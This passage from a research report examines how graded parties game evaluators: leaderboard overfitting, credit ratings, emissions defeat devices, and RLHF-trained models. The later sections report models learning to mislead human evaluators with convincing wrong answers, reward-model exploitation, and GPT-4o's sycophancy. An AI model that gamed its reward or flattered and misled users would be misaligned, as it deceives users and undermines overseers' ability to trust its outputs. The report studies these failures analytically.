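the error rate when applicants act on their estimate minus the error rate when they know the rule. They prove that everyone whose verdict changes because of secrecy would have passed under a public rule and now fails. Some of these people are unqualified, so secrecy can also correct mistakes. But if the share of applicants whose verdict changes is more than twice the error rate under a public rule, secrecy must do more harm than good, since the public rule can't have been wrong about most of them.

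In a simulation with a single, normally distributed feature, keeping the rule secret raised the classifier's error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few past decisions. The increase levelled off at about 30 points after 100 decisions, even though applicants' estimates were by then very close to the actual rule. Many applicants had to move just past the cutoff, where a small error in the estimate changed the verdict.

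Ghalme and colleagues also simulated gaming with 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when each applicant saw few past decisions, and still by about 4 points when each saw 4,096. When applicants had few decisions to learn from, the lender refused about half of the creditworthy applicants whom a public rule would have approved. Applicants who knew few other borrowers were at a disadvantage. One simulated applicant would have been approved on her true features, but nearly all of her contacts had been refused, so she changed her application and was refused too.

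The lender in these simulations used a rule designed for applicants who knew it exactly. Geary and Gouk's evaluator instead chose its secret tree according to how applicants would behave given their beliefs, which probably explains why secrecy helped it at first. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where the price of opacity was negative, and showed that an evaluator who can predict applicants' estimates of the rule can again learn a suitable one. An evaluator who keeps its rule secret therefore needs to know what applicants think the rule is, which is hard to find out.

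### Revealing part of the rule

An evaluator can also say something true but incomplete, as when an employer tells candidates which topics an interview will cover. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this kind of partial disclosure works perfectly. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and applicants at 1.9 or above are qualified. Applicants gain 1 if accepted and lose an amount equal to how far they raise their score. If the evaluator announces its cutoff, its best choice is 2. Everyone above 1 then moves up to 2, including the unqualified applicants between 1 and 1.9, and only 55% of decisions are correct.

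Suppose the evaluator keeps the cutoff at 2 but says only that it is either 1.8 or 2, and applicants think 1.8 is 90% likely. Unqualified applicants between 0.9 and 1.8 move up to 1.8 and stop there, because going on to 2 would cost another 0.2 and add only 10 percentage points to their perceived chance of acceptance. Those between 1.8 and 1.9 stay where they are for the same reason. Qualified applicants below 2 are at most 0.1 away, so they move up to 2 to be certain of acceptance. The evaluator therefore accepts every qualified applicant and rejects every unqualified one.

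This works only if applicants are wrong about the odds of each cutoff. If the evaluator used the two cutoffs with the odds that applicants expect, accuracy would average 55%, no better than announcing a cutoff of 2. It also works only until the first verdict leaks. Once applicants learn that someone who presented a score of 1.8 was rejected, they know the cutoff is 2, and accuracy drops back to 55%.

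*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* finds that partial disclosure can help without giving applicants false odds, because the cautious applicants it models ignore odds altogether. But naming more possible rules also deters qualified people who need to change their features to pass, so the most accurate policy usually lies between full disclosure and complete secrecy.

### Test sets that people query repeatedly

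A benchmark's hidden answer key is also a fixed secret rule. Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, asks entrants to predict labels for a set of examples and shows them their score on some of them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how an entrant with no skill can exploit these scores. The entrant submits many lists of random yes/no labels, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each label. With 4,000 scored labels and 500 random lists, the combined list should score about 58%, but it would get only about half of new examples right.

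Random lists that score above 50% are right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With $n$ scored labels and $k$ submissions, the inflation can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which was much too fine to prevent this. Rounding would begin to interfere only at increments of roughly $1/\sqrt n$, or 1.6 percentage points with 4,000 labels.

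Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Random lists soon stop producing visible improvements, because each success raises the bar for the next. The worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions:

$$O\!\left(\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}\right).$$

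The Ladder protects the answer key by revealing less, not by adding randomness, so an evaluator can make its rule harder to learn without making its verdicts noisy. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the Ladder kept score inflation small, while Kaggle's method became less accurate with every batch of submissions. On 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle photo competition, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking because entrants had overfitted very little.

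The version that tracks each team's best score assumes each team has only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that compares each submission, regardless of who made it, with the scores already on the leaderboard.

Thresholdout, the algorithm in Dwork, Feldman and colleagues' *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), does use noise. It is for analysts who develop a model on training data and check it against separate holdout data. For each check, it compares the results on the two datasets. If the results differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that the holdout result is similar. If they differ by more, it returns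 the holdout result with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning results.

The number of checks that Thresholdout can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of its size. Noise is much more effective here than it was against the student looking for a cutoff. The student learns a lot about the cutoff from each pass or fail, so an occasional wrong verdict only slows the search. With 4,000 labels, a random list of labels typically scores within one percentage point of 50%, and a little noise can hide that difference while leaving a real improvement of ten points easy to see. Small differences can still add up over many queries, so Thresholdout also needs a budget.

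### Choosing the tasks at random

These methods protect the answers to particular questions, but a developer can still learn what kinds of task a benchmark contains and train only for those. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game between an AI developer and an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. The developer's improvement on the tested tasks is real, and the harm comes from neglecting the others. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves something out, there are cases where the developer's best response is not the best model for society.

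Their alternative is to keep the tasks private and score the model on one drawn at random after the developer has committed to it. The developer then does best by maximising average performance over all the tasks it thinks might come up. Society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

$$4B\,d,$$

where $B$ is the largest difference that any two models can show on one task. The other factor, $d$, is the distance between the developer's beliefs about what the test will cover and the tasks' real importance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss can't exceed $B$ in any case, so the bound is informative only when $d$ is below a quarter.

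A developer who overestimates the evaluator's collection of tasks will train for tasks that could never come up, so the evaluator doesn't need to have every task the developer prepares for. As in the example with cutoffs of 1.8 and 2, this benefit comes from a mistaken belief, which repeated testing corrects.

One task also gives a very noisy score, which would be a serious flaw on a leaderboard where developers can enter many models and publish the best. Averaging $k$ tasks reduces the variance to about $\sigma^2/k$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a model's scores across tasks. But it also shows the developer $k$ tasks per round. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters and learns from each round, the bound on society's loss after $t$ rounds is

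$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+|F|},$$

where $|F|$ is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks, the bound remains informative for 33 rounds if the evaluator shows four tasks each time, but for only four rounds if it shows 32.

An evaluator can counter this by looking for neglected tasks and adding them. Truong and colleagues derive the number of tasks per round that best balances variance against leakage. When corrections are fast enough, it is approximately

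$$k^* \approx \sigma\sqrt{\rho\,|F|},$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the test distribution that the evaluator replaces each round. With 400 tasks, a 10% correction rate and a standard deviation of 0.3, this comes to about two tasks. That is very few for a public ranking, but the formula gives variance and leakage equal weight, and an evaluator who needed stable scores would choose more.

Truong and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simulation based on 48 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The simulated tasks drew on eight skills, and the evaluator initially knew only about tasks that used four of them. Without corrections, the developer's model drifted further from what society needed over 200 rounds, and it drifted faster when the evaluator showed more tasks. When the evaluator made corrections, the gap grew at first and then shrank. The gap was largest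 overall when the evaluator showed many tasks and corrected slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks.

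## What credit ratings and emissions tests show

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies shared their rating software with issuers of complex securities, so an issuer could test a deal before asking for a rating. But the agencies' analysts could depart from what the software allowed. Researchers can therefore compare what the software would have allowed for a deal, what the agency granted, and how the investment turned out.

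### How junk loans became AAA securities

A credit rating is an opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The scale runs from AAA at the top through AA, A, BBB, BB and B to D for default, and investors call anything below the BBB grades junk. The main rating agencies are S&P, Moody's and Fitch. The issuer of a security pays the agency that rates it.

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) is a company that buys a pool of loans, bonds or mortgage securities and pays for it by selling investors claims on the pool's income, in layers called tranches. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche takes the losses until it has nothing left, and then the next one does. *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) describes a \$300 million deal from 2003 whose loans had an average rating of BB−, which is junk. Even so, 79% of the deal could be rated AAA because the tranches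 below would absorb the first \$63.75 million of losses. AAA investors accepted interest of 0.6 percentage points above the benchmark rate, while BB investors wanted 8.25 points above it. An issuer therefore saves money by making the AAA tranche as large as the agency will allow.

S&P's model gave each asset in the pool a probability of default and each pair of assets a correlation, then simulated the pool many times. From the results it calculated a scenario default rate (SDR), the level of defaults that a tranche must survive to earn its rating. For an AAA tranche in a seven-year deal, Benmelech and Dlugosz put the requirement at

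$$P(\text{defaults} > \text{SDR}_{\text{AAA}}) \le 0.14\%.$$

In the median deal studied, the SDR for AAA was 41% of the pool. The underwriter (the bank arranging the deal) then simulated the pool's cash payments to check that the tranche would survive that many defaults.

The SDR depends heavily on the assumed correlations. For ten loans that each have a 10% chance of default, the chance that all ten default is one in ten billion if they default independently, but 10% if they always default together.

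Issuers could run the first step themselves because S&P distributed its software, CDO Evaluator, for free. One of its outputs was the share of the assets an issuer could remove and still just reach a given rating. Accounts of the second step differ. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) reports that the agencies also gave out cash-flow tools, while *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2012) reports that S&P did not distribute its cash-flow model publicly.

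Moody's published its rating method on its website. Gary Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, told the commission investigating the financial crisis that issuers who know a method will design their deals to fit it (*Statement of Gary Witt*, 2010). He still thought publication was worthwhile, because outsiders could suggest improvements and would probably notice if Moody's broke its own rules.

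Issuers seem to have exploited at least one known weakness. Until December 2005, S&P's model assumed that companies in different industries default independently, which made pools of corporate debt look safer. When S&P updated its criteria, it put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list, and 14 of those deals had ratings from S&P alone. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) quotes a Nomura Securities analyst who thought the issuers had probably picked S&P for its leniency. The error was systematic and public, so an issuer could exploit it just by choosing S&P.

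### When analysts went beyond the model

Griffin and Tang obtained one agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They did not name the agency, but Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in a later version of *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, identify it as S&P. Griffin and Tang compared each deal's actual AAA tranche with the largest one the model seemed to allow, which they took to be 100% of the pool minus the SDR. They call the difference the adjustment.

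| Deals | AAA share allowed by the model | Adjustment | Actual AAA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the lowest model share | 42.6% | 26.8 points | 69.4% |
| All 916 | 63.4% | 12.1 points | 75.5% |
| Fifth with the highest model share | About 85% | About 0 | 85.3% |

The average adjustment was 12.1 percentage points of the whole deal, so the AAA tranches were about a fifth larger than the model implied. In 2007, the last year of the sample, the average adjustment reached 18.2 points.

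The agencies said they also considered factors that the model left out, including the manager's experience, insurance and back-up sources of cash. Once Griffin and Tang accounted for the model's result and the size of the pool relative to its debts, these three factors explained less than 1% of the variation in adjustments. Adjustments were largest where the model allowed the least AAA, as if the AAA portion of each deal were moving toward a standard size whatever was in the pool.

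Deals that received large adjustments had worse downgrades up to July 2009 than the others, though they should have held up at least as well if the adjustments had reflected sound judgement. Griffin and Tang estimate that ten more points of adjustment raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by about 21% with all their controls, and by about 38% when they controlled only for the type of deal. They conclude that the model alone was more accurate than the final ratings. The final ratings were easy to beat, since only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings in their sample were still intact by then.

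Some of the 12.1 points may not have been discretionary. The cash-flow step counted interest income and money recovered after defaults, both of which can support a larger AAA tranche. In Benmelech and Dlugosz's sample, the median AAA tranche had to survive defaults of 41%, and the underwriters' simulations showed it surviving 48.5%, so the typical tranche passed the full procedure. Griffin and Tang checked this explanation on 408 deals and found that adjustments were, if anything, smaller where the cash-flow step left more room. The cash-flow step therefore probably doesn't explain which deals received large adjustments, but it could still justify part of the average adjustment.

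S&P was also lenient in a completely consistent way. In the published version of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) report that 91.2% of AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007 met only the agency's published default standard for AA. Combining this with the adjustments, they calculate that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. The lenient standard lasted for years, and the 2009 version of the study found no public announcement when it ended. Witt hoped that outsiders would catch departures from a published method, but that did not happen here.

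### Biased judgement is different from noise

The analysts adjusted ratings up 84% of the time. Random adjustments would have gone down about as often as up, leaving the average AAA share near the model's 63.4%. Because the analysts' discretion didn't behave like random error, these results don't show that deterministic evaluation is harder to game than noisy evaluation.

The bias also matched the agency's commercial interests. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of the same agency. The department that rated new deals used more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored existing deals, and the deals that benefited most from this were more likely to be downgraded later.

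Competition seems to have pushed ratings in the same direction. Griffin and colleagues (2013) studied 716 deals that both S&P and Moody's had rated. When Moody's model allowed 10 points more AAA than S&P's, S&P's analysts added about 7 points to their own model's result. When S&P's model allowed 10 points more, Moody's analysts added about 3.5. The final AAA tranches were also closer in size to what Moody's model allowed than to what S&P's model allowed, which suggests that underwriters more often designed deals around Moody's model.

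Witt's testimony describes how a bank could apply pressure. Around the end of 2004, someone at Goldman Sachs asked Moody's not to assign a particular lawyer to its CDOs for a year. The lawyer was known for exceptionally thorough reviews, which increased the banks' legal fees. Witt agreed, partly because he feared that a complaint to senior management would get the lawyer fired.

These issuers could lobby, threaten to leave and object to strict reviewers, but none of that would influence an honest random draw. The ratings evidence is therefore a reason to distrust discretion when the party being graded pays the grader. It shows little about what random error would have done, and it doesn't count against the lotteries that Braverman and Garg proposed.

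### One model and hundreds of similar deals

A fixed model is also risky because any mistake in it affects every deal. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) collected data on 3,912 tranches from deals backed mainly by corporate loans. About 63% of the deals had one of just four combinations of tranche ratings. In the middle half of deals, the AAA tranche made up 68% to 75% of the total. The rules about what managers could buy were also nearly the same across deals. For example, where a deal capped its holdings of other complex securities, the cap was usually 3% to 5%.

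Benmelech and Dlugosz suspect that issuers designed deals to fit a standard rating model, aiming for the highest rating at the lowest cost. They argue in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that any mistake in the model would then have been repeated across many deals. An issuer could benefit from such a mistake without knowing about it. An issuer that used the rating software to find the largest permissible AAA tranche would tend to end up with assets whose risks the software understated.

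The uniformity has other explanations. Benmelech and Dlugosz acknowledge that investors may have preferred familiar structures because they were easier to check. In Griffin and Tang's figures, the largest adjustments went to the deals for which the model allowed the least AAA, so at least some of the similarity in AAA tranches came from overriding the model rather than following it.

As of early 2009, the loan-backed deals had also avoided the heavy downgrades of the worst failures, CDOs backed by mortgage securities. Those CDOs accounted for \$218 billion of the \$520 billion that financial institutions had written off. On average, 70% of their assets were securities backed by home loans, and about three-quarters came from 2005 and 2006. When house prices fell across the country, these securities lost value together, so a model that underestimated this correlation would have been wrong about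 all of them at once.

### Ratings shopping

Ratings shopping means approaching several agencies and using only the best ratings. Before the crisis, an underwriter who disliked a rating could pay a small fee to break the contract and keep the rating hidden. Shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

If agencies are honest and work independently, investors should be wary of a security with only one AAA rating, because another agency may have refused to give it one. A second AAA rating should reassure them. Investors did seem to think this way, as Griffin and colleagues found that investors charged about 0.05 percentage points more interest on AAA tranches of CDOs that only one of the two big agencies had rated. At a slightly lower estimate of 0.04 points, the extra interest was worth about \$1.5 million on an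 average deal, roughly three times the cost of another rating.

Two studies disagree about whether the investors were right.

| | Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) | Griffin and colleagues (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Securities studied | 30,499 tranches, mostly mortgage-related, that CDOs had bought | AAA tranches of 2,790 CDOs |
| Outcomes recorded until | January 2008 | June 2010 |
| Share with a single rating | About 6%, counting all three agencies | About 11%, counting only S&P and Moody's |
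| Which did worse | Those with a single rating | Those that both S&P and Moody's rated |

Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with more than one. Among AAA tranches, the difference was 13.8 points. These results depend on their controls for the type of security and the year of issue. Without those controls, tranches with one rating were downgraded less often (12.8%) than those with two (16.2%) or three (21.8%). Their data also end before most of the downgrades.

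Griffin and colleagues had two more years of data and recorded events of default, which occur when a deal breaks conditions in its own contract and do not depend on the agencies' opinions. The odds of such an event for CDOs rated by only one of the two big agencies were 0.28 times the odds for those rated by both, or 0.37 times after controlling for the interest rate investors had charged. The results were similar for CDOs backed by asset-backed securities, the type whose holdings Benmelech and Dlugosz had studied.

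Both findings could be true, because the studies looked at different securities. An issuer of mortgage securities might have shown investors only the one good rating it could get, while a CDO issuer might have persuaded both agencies to give the rating it wanted. Griffin and colleagues call the second practice catering. On the same deals, the two agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of correlation by 57%. Yet among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96.3% by value.

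A second rating adds little if the second agency is trying to match the first. If two graders each wrongly pass 10% of bad deals, only 1% of bad deals get past both when the graders are independent, but 10% do when the second always copies the first. Catering may not fully explain the CDO results, however. Issuers may have sought two ratings for their weaker deals because investors found a second rating reassuring.

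### Laboratory tests and the road

Emissions tests are a clearer example of a fixed procedure, because the result comes from an instrument and nobody negotiates over it. Until 2017, the European Union approved new cars using the New European Driving Cycle, a drive of about 20 minutes on rollers in a laboratory. The regulations specified the car's speed for every second. Carmakers could legally prepare for the test, for example by starting with a fully charged battery.

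The *From Laboratory to Road* reports by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records from more than a million cars. Cars sold in 2001 emitted about 8% more on the road than in the laboratory, and cars sold in 2017 emitted about 39% more. The official test had hardly changed in that time, but the rewards for a good result had grown as governments tied taxes and manufacturers' targets to the test results.

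In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) used fuel records from Dutch drivers to document the widening gap. They also calculated that car buyers may have gained from the gaming overall, although it harmed the environment. The official figures misled buyers about fuel costs, but gaming was a cheaper way for carmakers to comply than building more efficient cars, and carmakers passed part of the saving on through lower prices.

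Volkswagen fitted cars with a defeat device, software that recognises a test and changes how the car runs. According to a September 2015 notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the software used clues such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. During a test, a car on rollers follows a known speed pattern while its steering wheel barely moves. When the software detected this, it switched on the full emissions controls. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

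Regulators could not have discovered this by repeating the official test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence by putting portable instruments in diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit.

In 2017, the European Union began to require on-road tests for nitrogen oxides. A test drive lasts 90 to 120 minutes and covers town, country and motorway driving, but the route and traffic vary. The first version allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, far less than the average of about seven times the limit that diesel cars had emitted on the road a few years earlier. Diesel models approved under the new rules were much cleaner in normal driving. Less predictable testing probably explains part of the improvement, though regulators had also become stricter after the Volkswagen scandal and carmakers had fitted better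 equipment. Carmakers still know the range of temperatures and driving styles that counts as a valid test.

Official carbon dioxide figures still come from a laboratory. The European Union replaced the old test cycle with a longer and more realistic one, and the gap between official and real-world emissions fell to about 8% for cars sold in Germany in 2018. The International Council on Clean Transportation found that it had risen to about 14% by 2022. The European Commission used data from fuel meters built into cars registered in 2021 and put the gap at around 20% for petrol and diesel models. The new cycle is just as predictable as the old one, so it narrowed the gap by being more accurate. The later rise suggests that carmakers may be learning to do well on the new cycle too.

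### Pollution on days without monitoring

A predictable schedule can encourage gaming even when the measurement is accurate. Many American air-quality monitors take a reading only once every six days, on dates the government publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to estimate particle levels on the days in between. Weather and ordinary business don't follow a six-day cycle, so average pollution should be the same whether or not the monitors are running.

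Air pollution was about 1.6% higher on days without monitoring. The difference was greatest when an area was at risk of breaking federal limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to coordinate the reductions. The average effect is small, but a monitor that samples only the cleaner days will make an area's air look better than it is.

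Choosing the same number of days at random, and keeping them secret, would remove the advantage of cleaning up only on monitored days. It would also make each year's average somewhat noisier, because some years would include more bad days than others by chance. Daily monitoring would avoid both problems but cost more. Neither option requires noisy instruments, so a regulator can make the timing of an evaluation unpredictable without making each reading less reliable.

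### How these firms differ from a model in training

Banks and carmakers had to commit a lot of money before they could benefit from gaming. A CDO issuer had to assemble assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, pay about \$500,000 for a rating and find buyers. A carmaker had to design an engine years before selling it. The 916 deals in Griffin and Tang's sample took eleven years to accumulate. By comparison, Rad and colleagues' model trained on more than 10,000 problems, with several graded answers to each.

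Firms also risk punishment. Volkswagen agreed to pay \$4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties in the United States, where two of its employees went to prison. A model in training has no money or reputation to lose, so it can learn a trick even if the trick rarely succeeds.

An issuer using the free rating software was in a position more like that of a model trained by reinforcement learning. It could change a deal, see the exact result and try again at almost no cost, with no penalty for discarded versions. But a person still had to decide what to change, whereas reinforcement learning does this automatically.

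## How models trained on human judgement game it

People grade inconsistently, but that alone does not stop models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from learning tricks to score well. One reason is that people share many of the same weaknesses. Another is that the model usually trains against a fixed scorer fitted to people's judgements, rather than directly against people.

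### How consistent are human raters?

People often disagree with their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten ChatGPT users compared pairs of answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their first choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 repeats (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), people grading an AI system were more consistent, giving repeated questions the same mark 82% of the time.

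Agreement between people varies even more. It was close to 80% on 300 pairs of answers in *TaP* (2025), and 71.4% among the experts who made 5,651 comparisons for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers judged 60 pairs of texts and agreed on their overall preference only 51.9% of the time, about the rate expected from random choice.

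Some of this disagreement is a matter of taste. The experts agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. Much of it comes from close calls. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements among five annotators were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a winner.

Suppose that every pair does have a better answer, and that each rater independently picks the worse one with probability $e$. Two raters then agree with probability

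$$(1-e)^2+e^2.$$

An agreement rate of 71.4% implies that each rater errs about 17% of the time. As with AI judges, a majority vote would correct most of these errors only if they were independent. Raters who are all fooled by the same wrong answer still agree with each other, so a high agreement rate can hide the errors that matter most for gaming.

### Errors that raters share

Ratings that look like random noise can still lean in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part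 of this, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Raters also share preferences for certain kinds of presentation. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset that developers had used to train several public reward models. When only one of two answers had list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A list may be easier to read, so some of these choices may not be mistakes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two clearer errors: judging an answer more helpful because it is longer, and preferring a wrong answer because it is fluent.

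The evidence that people reward agreement is more mixed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people are more likely to choose answers that match the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. (Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief.) But people chose the flattering answer only about half the time when Bharadwaj and colleagues showed them pairs that differed mainly in flattery.

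Who rates the answers may explain the difference. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, because that person may hold the false belief. They did not test this. If they are right, ordinary chatbot users should reward agreement more than hired annotators do.

### Wrong answers that people approve

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on stand-ins for human judgement produces answers that fool real people. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve difficult coding problems.

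The researchers trained the question-answering model against a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments, and separately against one fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too little human data to fit a reward model for programming, so they based the reward on a pilot study in which evaluators had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests available and 0 otherwise.

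They then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the arguments, and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
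|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this question-answering task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest programming tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

Random error can't explain this increase. If an evaluator's mistakes depended only on whether an output was correct, the evaluator would be as likely to approve a wrong output before training as after it. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase reflects how the wrong outputs were written. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every one of the three to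 five tests an evaluator wrote. Evaluators did not put in less effort, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs.

These evaluators had not scored the model's outputs during training, and they were inconsistent enough to make many mistakes before that training. The model still gamed their judgement because it had learned to exploit weaknesses in a fixed stand-in for human evaluators, and many people shared those weaknesses. However, the models were small by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

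In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

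Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. Asking more users would have measured more precisely how much they liked the update, but would not have revealed that they liked it partly for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and the company promised to add one. Its explanation is plausible but not confirmed by experiment, since the update changed several things at once.

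### From noisy people to a fixed scorer

In standard RLHF, human inconsistency ends before the model starts training against the reward. Developers fit the reward model $r$ to raters' comparisons so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

After training a reward model on noisy human judgements, developers freeze it. The frozen model is a deterministic evaluator because, apart from small rounding effects, it gives the same answer the same score every time.

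Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to a nonsensical one 90% of the time, and a flattering answer to an equally accurate blunt one 60% of the time. A reward model trained on enough of these comparisons scores the correct answer $\ln(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ points above the nonsensical one, and the flattering answer $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$ points above the blunt one. Raters choose the blunt answer 40% of the time, but the reward model always ranks it lower.

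Now suppose raters also press the wrong button at random in 20% of comparisons. The observed preferences fall to 74% and 56%, and the gaps in score shrink to 1.05 and 0.24 but keep their direction. More data would make the estimates of these gaps more precise, but wouldn't remove the preference for correct answers or for flattery.

Training then exaggerates whatever gap is left. In the idealised form of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

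$$e^{\beta(r(a)-r(b))},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of optimization. If the flattering and blunt answers were equally likely at first, the 0.41-point gap makes the flattering one 60% likely at $\beta=1$, 88% at $\beta=5$ and 98% at $\beta=10$. A mild preference among raters becomes almost uniform behaviour in the model. With the extra button errors, the last figure is still 92%. Random error weakens the incentive to flatter, but it weakens the incentive to be correct too, and a developer who trains harder to recover one also recovers the other.

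A majority preference for agreement doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues prove that, under light optimization, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the average of $\ln(p/(1-p))$ over pairs of an agreeing and a correcting answer, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the agreeing one. Suppose 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd, only 1% do. The average is about −0.1, so very light optimization makes agreement slightly rarer. Stronger optimization almost eliminates the absurd answers and makes the plausible flattering ones more likely, so agreement becomes more common again.

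Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one, then generated and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

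### Errors that the reward model adds

Random mistakes average out only where there are many comparisons. If only three pairs in the data include an answer with footnotes, and raters have no view on footnotes, there is a one-in-eight chance that they pick the footnoted answer all three times. A reward model fitted to those pairs may then consistently score footnotes highly, a systematic error that a language model can learn to exploit.

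Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the labels on a random share of comparisons before fitting reward models. With half of them swapped, the labels carried no information about quality, but the reward models' scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with answer length, up from 0.16 with the original labels. Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses. Even with the models trained on pure noise, the scores of the chosen responses rose steadily as the number of responses grew. This would have looked like progress to a developer watching only the training reward, but a reward model trained on the original labels scored the chosen responses no higher.

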